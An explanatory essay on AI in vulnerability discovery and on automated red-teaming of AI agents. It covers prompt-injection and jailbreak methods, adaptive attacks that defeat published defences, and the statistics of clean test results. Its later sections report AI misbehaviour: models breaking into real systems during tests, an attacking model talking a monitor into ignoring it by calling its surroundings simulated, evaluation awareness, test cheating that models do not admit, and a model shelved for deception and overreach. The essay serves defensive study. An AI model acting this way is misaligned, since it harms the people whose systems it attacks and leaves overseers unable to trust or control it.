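Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer who argued in August that a rumour of a flaw can be enough. Knowing only roughly what a problem was about, the maintainer used AI agents to find it and could have exploited it before the public patch existed. The developer Simon Willison commented that such speed appears incompatible with open-source projects' embargoes, in which a few people prepare a fix in private.

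This is one person's experience, and it does not show how often agents fail when they start from a rumour. If the experience is common, though, a shorter embargo would give fewer people a chance to accidentally reveal something, but it would also leave the people who package software less time to prepare the fix and get it to users.

### Six months of Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what happens when defenders get a powerful model first. It uses public records to compare the flaws disclosed by Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners, and by IBM, which joined in May, before and after they gained access to Mythos Preview.

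Mosk measured how much more the Glasswing firms' figures changed than those of firms without access, because a before-and-after comparison of the Glasswing firms alone could not separate the model's effect from a worldwide trend. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models throughout the period. A second group was 26 large non-Chinese firms. Some of these may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so comparisons with them include only flaws published by the end of May.

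| Change at the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | down 65% | down 37%, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | down 45%, not significant | down 66% |
| Share already exploited when published | down 71% | down 61% |
| Number exploited | too few cases to estimate reliably | no detectable change |

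Disclosures rose by about 36 flaws per firm each month, on top of the earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew about two and a half times, so the rise did not consist of trivial bugs. Disclosures of flaws known to have been found by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32. A test that set the launch date a year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the firms' disclosures were already following a different trend.

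The smaller figure of 40 percent deserves more attention than the headline result because it comes from comparing the Glasswing firms with large non-Chinese firms, which resemble them more closely in some ways than the Chinese firms do. The average Chinese firm disclosed less than one flaw a month. But the comparison with non-Chinese firms covers only the first two months after the launch, and the effect relative to Chinese firms grew later. The true effect of access probably lies between the two figures.

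The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because companies publish more flaws. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent, the Glasswing firms' one-month rate before the launch. If it then publishes 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.6 percent. Mosk attributes the fall in the share exploited to this kind of dilution. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

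The study therefore provides no evidence that the extra disclosures helped attackers, which counts against Rescorla's fear. But it does not show that the programme prevented attacks. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days under attack should eventually fall, and so far it hasn't. Mosk expects any such effect to appear late, because attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in this period when the programme launched.

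The attacks are also too few for precise estimates. The data rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. The three-month comparison with Chinese firms rests on eight exploited flaws in their products and 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Attacks on Chinese products also tend to come to light later, a median of 175 days after publication. Mosk calls the decline in the share exploited "suggestive rather than established".

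Mosk also found that independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code later reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the drop may continue an earlier decline, but if the researchers moved on because the firms were now finding the flaws themselves, other software gained from the researchers' attention.

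Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with published working exploits rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not increase. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. AI could increase that capacity by making each attack easier to prepare and carry out.

The firms with access fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before. In one set of reports from an outside programme, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. This result covers only flaws for which the makers had released fixes. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but the study's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Mosk could not observe when users installed the fixes.

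### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

People recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in all software between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Clubic reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent, a share that has stayed roughly steady. (The Glasswing firms' earlier rate happens to be the same number, but it counts only attacks within a month of publication.)

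Only 1.4 percent of recorded flaws are used in a known attack, so a defender who could identify them in advance could ignore the rest. But when the total doubles and that share stays the same, about twice as many flaws are exploited, roughly 1,400 instead of fewer than 700.

This differs from the Glasswing firms, where the total rose and the number exploited did not. Attackers may have turned to software whose makers had less help, or observers may have become better at noticing attacks. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the 2026 count may still change as attackers exploit recently published flaws.

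### Access, updates and people

The case for optimism is that defenders have always had an advantage in principle, because one correct patch can remove a flaw from every copy of a program, while attackers have to find a replacement. Developers can also search new code before release, so some flaws never reach users. If old code has a limited stock of flaws and models on both sides find mostly the same ones, a defender who searches first can leave attackers with very few. Glasswing's early results are consistent with this, and Ozment and Schechter found that the stock of old flaws can shrink even when only people are searching.

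Pessimists can accept all of that and still expect attackers to gain. Schell's old complaint still applies, since defenders have to close almost every hole, while an attacker can fail thousands of times and lose little. Attackers can also learn from each patch where to look, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit what they learn. Even in the optimists' model, defenders may have to find well over 90 percent of flaws before the chance of a break-in falls much. Until defenders reach that level, more searching by both sides mostly gives attackers more flaws to choose from.

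Which case applies depends first on who has the better model, and for how long. Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during the months Mosk studied. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results Mosk cites, found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. A lead of that length helps defenders only if they can repair their software in that time. At their November pace, maintainers would need far longer to clear the backlog from Anthropic's open-source scans.

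Update speed matters just as much, because it determines how many machines a patch protects before attackers learn from it. The maker of a browser that updates itself within a day can publish fixes with little risk, but a router whose owner never updates it remains vulnerable to every flaw its maker fixes and announces. For such devices, Rescorla's warning may be closer to the truth now than it was in 2005, since attackers can quickly turn each published patch into an attack on machines that will never receive it.

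Whether a flaw gets patched depends on the maintainers' resources. A company with many engineers can turn a model's findings into repairs, and the Glasswing firms did so without a measurable slowdown. A volunteer project with the same findings may be left with known, unpatched flaws that an attacker's model could also find. Automation has probably helped defenders more than attackers in software with early access to strong models, fast updates and paid staff, but it has more likely favoured attackers in volunteer-run software and in devices that people rarely update.

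## Automated red-teaming of AI models and agents, 2022 to 2026

People can also attack the language models that now search software for flaws. Many of these models work as agents with access to a user's mail, files and accounts, so an attacker who misleads one can act with the user's permissions.

Suppose the library replaces its room guide with an AI agent that answers visitors' emails. A visitor asks about a room and adds an instruction to send back the librarian's password, and the agent sends it. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. The attack works because the agent receives the librarian's orders and the visitor's email as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey, not because a line of code lacks a check. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get the model to do something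 its developer has forbidden.

Developers look for both kinds of failure with automated red-teaming, in which programs, usually AI models, search for inputs or situations that make an AI system behave badly. When developers change the system and search again, they are running an attack-and-patch loop.

### One model against another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing half a million opening questions for the chatbot. A classifier, a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

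The team then trained a better attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring results. This attacker drew an offensive answer more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the same word. It was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, much as a fuzzer can trigger the same bug hundreds of times. When the team made the questions more varied, fewer of them succeeded.

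Perez and colleagues suggested repairs such as removing offensive examples from the training data and blocking certain phrases. They also warned that the classifier would raise false alarms, which people can discard, and miss some failures, which nobody looks at. Biases in the training data could limit both the attacker and the classifier, so they might miss the same failures.

Human attackers and automated methods tested somewhat different things. In an existing collection of questions by paid human attackers, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent for any automated method. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that people had made on Anthropic's models. Larger models were harder to attack if Anthropic had trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback,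 but size made no clear difference for the other types.

### Google's repairs to Gemini

Google later ran the whole attack-and-patch loop on its Gemini models. In the main tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains an attacker's instruction. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if the agent issues a command that would send that information to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, so the oracle is about as dependable as a crash detector.

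Google built several automated attackers. Two repeatedly rewrote instructions in ordinary language, and a third searched through random-looking text. Each had to find one instruction that worked across many conversations it had not seen. In every setting, at least one attacker succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations against an unprotected version of Gemini 2.0. Finding a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

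To repair the model, Google generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that ignored the attacker and completed the user's task. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the email tool but left out the calendar tool, so that Google could see whether the lesson carried over. New attacks, made specifically against each version, gave these success rates for stealing a passport number:

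| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching rewrites (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Writer and critic models | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In the table, the average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent, a drop of more than half. Google describes this as a reduction of about 47 percent, meaning percentage points. But an adversary would choose the best attacker available, and that attacker still succeeded almost every time on the calendar tool.

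The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model than 2.0. Google thinks this extra capability probably made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, because models that are better at following instructions are sometimes also better at following an attacker's instructions.

Adding a warning helped much more in the hardest case. When Google followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, the best attacker's success rate on the calendar tool fell from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8 percent for Gemini 2.0, which lacked the special training. However, users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example when booking a flight. Shi and colleagues also suspect that defences like this one suit their simple tests and might fail against attacks that take several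 steps.

### A trained attacker for a browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find multi-step attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions there, and revise the attack.

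OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because the company hides the agent's full reasoning from users. The company reports that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

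OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked and gave it to all Atlas users. It also used records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. Some of the attack strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

The company does not explain how it decided whether an attack had succeeded, and it gives no attack success rates from before or after the repair. Its account therefore shows that the loop found new failures and led to a product change, but not how much safer the product became.

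### Petri and the system cards

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model for bad tendencies rather than for ways to steal data. A researcher writes a short instruction, and an "auditor" model uses it to simulate a situation, including the people and software tools in it, and hold a long conversation with the target model. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says this lets a researcher test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work.

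Petri automates the search and the judging, and leaves any repair to the model's developers. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the company added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic in January 2026 because models had begun to recognise that they were being tested. The problem has since grown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that this recognition had influenced the model's behaviour.

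Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat summarises the results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent of the time with them.

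If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86 percent of the time. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that the model failed easily in some situations and resisted attacks in others, so the average describes neither very well.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded against it 0.41 percent of the time when it worked as a coding agent, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in coding had been zero in February, so Anthropic may have strengthened its attacks in between.

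In the June system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. Newer models seem harder to attack in these tests, though the developer chose most of the tests itself.

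### Attackers who adapt

The weakest tests replay a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned their attacks for each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

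| Type of defence | Example | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model to distrust it | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Train the model on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Screen the text with a separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the agent twice and compare its actions | MELON | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting let through about 1 percent of attacks and Meta SecAlign 2 percent. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. These rates show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set is very weak evidence of how a defence will fare against an attacker who studies it. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different tasks and models.

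Nasr and colleagues also compared an automated search with more than 500 people who attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the people, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people competed with one search method. But in the other 31 percent of cases, a developer relying on that search would have missed a working attack. Attacking models have improved since 2025, and OpenAI's attacker found strategies that the company's human testers had not, so the gap may have narrowed.

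*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their own rules in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. AI systems judged the attempts first, and human experts reviewed appeals.

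The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, so real attackers would usually do worse.

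For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In software, a falling rate of discovery can suggest that few flaws remain, but the rate here did not fall. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could reword a successful attack and have it counted again. In one case, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The steady rate may therefore be due as much to reuse as to a large number of different weaknesses.

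Attacks that work on strong models often work on weaker ones too, but the reverse is rare. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore get a perfect score without learning much.

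In June 2026, the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found the same divide between fixed and adaptive attacks in tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Jailbreaks that put a harmful request into a ready-made disguise succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from an attacking model that rewrote its request after each refusal, and it usually needed only one or two revisions.

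### The software loop and the AI loop

The loops follow the same steps, but most steps yield weaker evidence when the target is a model.

| Step | Ordinary program | AI model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Generated inputs, guided by the code they reach | Generated messages, documents or whole simulated situations |
| Detection | Crash detector or sanitizer | Judging model, or a check of the agent's actions |
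| Demonstration | The same input usually causes the same failure | The same input may fail only some of the time |
| Repair | A change to a few lines of code | Retraining, a filter or a changed instruction |
| Check | Replay the proof and run the program's tests | Repeat old attacks many times and make new ones |
| Deployment | Each user installs an update | The developer can update a hosted model for everyone |

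Automated red-teaming has no good equivalent of code coverage. If a fuzzer reaches 30 percent of a program's code, the tester knows that the other 70 percent is untested. But nobody can list all the emails an agent might receive, so a tester cannot say what share of them an automated attacker has covered.

A judging model is necessary when the failure depends on what the agent's output means. A program can detect that an agent sent a passport number to a stranger, but it cannot easily detect that an answer was deceptive. In most scenarios in the 2026 competition, a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user.

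The results depend heavily on which failures count. Dziemian and colleagues' rates imply that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. Its score was 0.5 percent because its answers usually failed the second check, for example by revealing what had happened. A user whose money was stolen would probably count every harmful action as a failure.

Attackers can also fool the judge, much as some contestants in 2016 found ways to score without repairing anything. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker trained to maximise a judge's score may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of the target's, and they checked all their attacks by hand. In AI4I's study, three models re-examined every apparent success, and a majority vote decided whether it counted. Re-examination removes false alarms, but it cannot find failures that the first judge missed.

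A successful attack may not work twice, because models usually generate text partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again.

A developer cannot confirm a repair by replaying an attack once. If an attack works half the time, one replay has a 50 percent chance of failing even without a repair. Five replays would all fail by chance only about 3 percent of the time, but those failures would be evidence about only one wording of the attack.

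Software and AI models differ most in how developers repair them. A programmer can add one line to the library program, and a reviewer can read that line and work out what it changes. Retraining alters the many numerical weights that determine a model's behavior, and nobody can work out the effects by reading the changes, so the developer has to find side effects by testing.

A filter avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is Mythos with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added so that anyone can use it. But a filter is often a model too, with its own errors, and anyone who gets past it has access to the unrepaired model.

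Fixes are easier to deploy in the AI loop. OpenAI could replace the browser agent for all its users without waiting for them to install anything, whereas many home router owners never install patches. After retraining, attackers also have no changed line of code to study, although they can still probe the new model. Developers lose these advantages if they have released a model for people to run on their own machines, because old copies stay in use.

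### Whether repairs carry over

A repair to a model has to work against attacks that nobody has tried, and old attacks can be a misleading test of that. In tests of Gemini 2.5, Google replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92 to 18 percent. The prompts involved five tools that the training had not covered, so the repair had carried over to new tools. But the best adaptive attacker still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

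The success rate of replayed attacks fell to 18 percent, so people who copy published attacks will succeed less often, which is useful if most attackers copy. But a skilled attacker can still use adaptive attacks, which succeeded 94.6 percent of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the worst result in the 2026 competition. Attackers succeeded 16.2 percent of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9 percent of the time when it used tools such as email. Nobody tested the same model without Google's training, and Google's detailed results were for a smaller version called Flash, so these rates do not show that the training failed. But the training concerned tools that the agent called by name, and its effects may not have extended to buttons and advertisements on a screen.

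Nasr and colleagues draw on earlier research on image recognition, in which training on a fixed collection of attacks tended to stop only those attacks and close variants. Robustness improved when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, but only for the types of attack it generated. OpenAI continually trains its agent against its best attacker, which is closer to this approach than to training once on a stored set. Google's evaluation used the same attack methods as its training, so it could not measure protection against other methods.

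The second danger is that a repair makes the system less useful. If the library's developers train its agent to ignore every instruction in an email, the agent may also ignore a librarian who forwards a visitor's message and asks for a reply. Google reports no noticeable loss of ability in Gemini 2.5, which scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The score is reassuring about general quality, but it could easily fail to reflect a few requests that the model now wrongly refuses.

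The trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing legitimate use is easier to see with filters. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block much legitimate mail. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1, the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but its separate safety classifiers still blocked some legitimate work.

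Repairs can also fail to last. In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. In the September card, it reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

These cases show that developers cannot assume good behaviour will carry over from one model to the next. They do not prove that one repair undid another, because a new model differs from the last in many ways. In ordinary software, a fix normally stays in the code unless someone changes it, but model developers have to test for old failures each time they train a new model. Neither Google nor OpenAI reports whether retraining against prompt injection brought back other kinds of failure.

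Anthropic largely dealt with the problems it found in June by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai service gives the model before each conversation, and planned to address them in training later. Such a change works like an emergency patch. It is fast and easy to reverse, but it helps only where the new instructions are present. According to Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than when businesses reached it directly without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model may therefore be running it without the fix.

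### Raising the price of an attack

Developers reply that they never expected to stop every attack. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, says it is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'", and aims to keep making its agents harder to exploit. Shi and colleagues argue that training alone cannot solve the problem, so developers need several layers of defence to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

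This is a sensible goal, and some evidence suggests that developers can achieve it. In the 2026 competition, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. That difference would matter to an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks exposure with each one.

But success rates are an imperfect measure of the effort an attack takes. Google counted how many times each attacker had to query Gemini to find its best instruction. In the five cases where it could compare Gemini 2.0 with 2.5, the count rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in three. On the calendar tool, the best attacker needed 4,320 queries against 2.0 and 2,160 against 2.5. The counts are noisy, and the attackers often ended up with a less effective instruction, but the counts are not evidence that finding an attack took more effort. AI4I's results are similar, since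 the attacks that worked usually did so after one or two revisions.

A low success rate also does less to deter attackers who can reach many targets at almost no cost. Suppose someone sends a malicious calendar invitation to 1,000 people whose agents have both of Google's protections. At a success rate of 6.2 percent, the attacker would still obtain about 62 passport numbers. The attacker would obtain fewer if early failures triggered an alarm and Google blocked the remaining invitations. The value of a repaired model therefore depends partly on monitoring, which most of these tests leave out.

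The cost of an attack can also fall again even if the defence does not change. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as its underlying models do, and outsiders will have better models too. An estimate that an attack costs $1,000 should therefore include the date it was made.

The argument also does not apply to failures that can occur without an attacker. Petri tests for deception and other behaviour that could arise while an agent is doing ordinary work for an honest user. Making attacks harder does not prevent these failures, so developers need to know how often they would happen in normal use.

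## What a clean red-team result can certify

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back for directions.

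A failure like this can establish that a model does not meet a standard. The model fell short of OpenAI's standard, and good results on other tests would not have changed that. A pass would have shown only that this version had not failed these tests in a way OpenAI's checks could detect.

Developers increasingly need to show that a danger is absent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing of an earlier Astra model in August and paused some internal work because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A clean red-team result is often the main evidence that a developer with such a policy can offer.

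### The argument from silence

The reasoning from "the loop finds nothing more" to "the agent is safe" needs four premises:

1. If the agent had failed during the search, the checks would have noticed.
2. The search was large enough to reveal any failure common enough to matter.
3. The agent will meet similar situations in use, and will behave in them as it did in the tests.
4. Neither the agent nor its attackers will change much.

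Even the first premise is doubtful. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The review had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

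A check can also miss a failure that it examines. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors, which used Claude Opus 4.8, on the transcript of the worst one. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the attacking model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the attacking model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

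Tests that award points for completing a task have the opposite weakness, because a model can earn the points by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for such cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

### The rule of three

Arithmetic partly determines how large a search has to be. Suppose the library's developers run their email agent on 10,000 ordinary messages, and it leaks nothing. Let *p* be the true chance of a leak on any one message. If the messages are independent, the chance of no leaks in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

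The developers want to rule out any value of *p* that would make their clean result a fluke, meaning something that happens less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three says that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular agent is that safe. That probability would also depend on what the developers had reason to believe before the trials.

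After 10,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within that bound.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

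Three hundred leaked passwords a day would do far more harm than 300 wrong room names. For failures so harmful that even one a year is too many, the developers would need more than a billion clean trials.

A check that misses some leaks weakens the bound in proportion. If it catches only half of all leaks, 10,000 trials without a recorded leak are consistent with up to 600 leaks a day rather than 300.

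A moderate sample can easily miss a rare failure. The three incidents from July involved six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have missed all six about 64 percent of the time.

Independence also matters. Four of the six runs repeated a single exercise, and all four attacked the same real company. Repeating a test adds little if the situation largely decides the outcome, as it seemed to in the prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6. If the library's developers had written 100 messages and run each 100 times, they would have 10,000 trials but perhaps only 100 independent ones. They could claim only that the agent fails on fewer than 3 percent of such messages.

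### Repairing until the result is clean

The rule of three applies to one fixed system, but an attack-and-patch loop keeps changing the system it tests. Once the developers retrain the agent, the clean trials they have already run are evidence only about earlier versions. If a loop runs ten rounds of 10,000 trials and changes the model after each of the first nine, only the last 10,000 trials count towards the bound for the final model.

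Stopping at the first clean round also overstates confidence. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.03 percent and none of the repairs has any effect. Each round of 10,000 trials still has a 5 percent chance of coming back clean, so the chance of at least one clean round in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Developers who stopped at that round would report 95 percent confidence even though the repairs had done nothing. They can avoid this by running a single fresh test after the last repair, with a size chosen in advance.

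Small changes for the worse are also hard to detect. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the second without some early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

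### When someone chooses the inputs

The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the distribution of inputs the developers sampled from, but an attacker has no reason to draw from that distribution.

If one email in a million contains wording that makes the library's agent reveal the password, a test on 10,000 random emails will be clean 99 percent of the time, and the bound it gives, 0.03 percent, will be correct. But an attacker who finds that wording can succeed every time. The trap door in Multics was an extreme case, because its triggering password would almost never have come up in ordinary use.

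A red team deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail, so its failed attempts are stronger evidence of safety than the same number of random inputs. But they don't give a failure rate, because ten thousand attempts by one automated attacker may all be variations on a few methods, and a different attacker may use better ones. Adaptive attacks got through most of the defences that had stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list. A system can also do well because its attackers are weak. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, an entrant that did nothing would have placed third because its rivals so rarely managed to attack.

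When a red team fails to break a system, the result supports a claim about effort, for example that skilled people with certain tools could not break it in 40 hours. Such claims can be useful. The UK government, summarising AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is about a 40-fold improvement, although every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Like estimates of what an attack costs, these claims become outdated as attackers improve.

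Blind spots that the attacker and defender share are harder to account for. A developer may use one family of models to write the attacks, judge the results and defend the product. If none of those models can detect a kind of failure, running more trials will not reveal it. The Claude monitor that accepted another Claude model's story about a simulation may be an example, though a monitor from another company might have accepted it too. Using several unrelated attackers and judges reduces this risk, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing which failures they all miss.

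### Estimating what remains

A red team that has found some failures can use the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once to estimate how much it has yet to discover. Researchers also use this method, called Good–Turing estimation, to estimate how many species an ecological survey has missed.

Imagine setting aside one trial at random and asking whether it would have shown a new kind of failure to someone who had seen all the others. It would if its kind of failure appeared in no other trial. The share of such trials is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next trial will show something new:

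chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

If 10,000 trials reveal 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the estimated chance that the next trial will fail in a new way is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12 percent. At that rate, an agent that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail in unfamiliar ways about 1,200 times on the first day. The developers could repair all 40 known kinds perfectly and still face those failures.

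The estimate depends on how the red team sorts failures into kinds. The team will seem to have found very little of what exists if it counts every rewording of one attack as a new kind, and nearly everything if it lumps different failures together. The estimate is also zero when every kind has appeared at least twice, which is too optimistic for a short search. In that case the rule of three is safer, with "a new kind of failure" as the event that has not occurred.

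Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments suggest that a developer could need a rapidly growing number of machines to keep searching until the estimate is low enough. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same known bugs in half the time. But it might add only one new bug if the search time stayed the same, so finding ten more would take 1,024 times as many machines.

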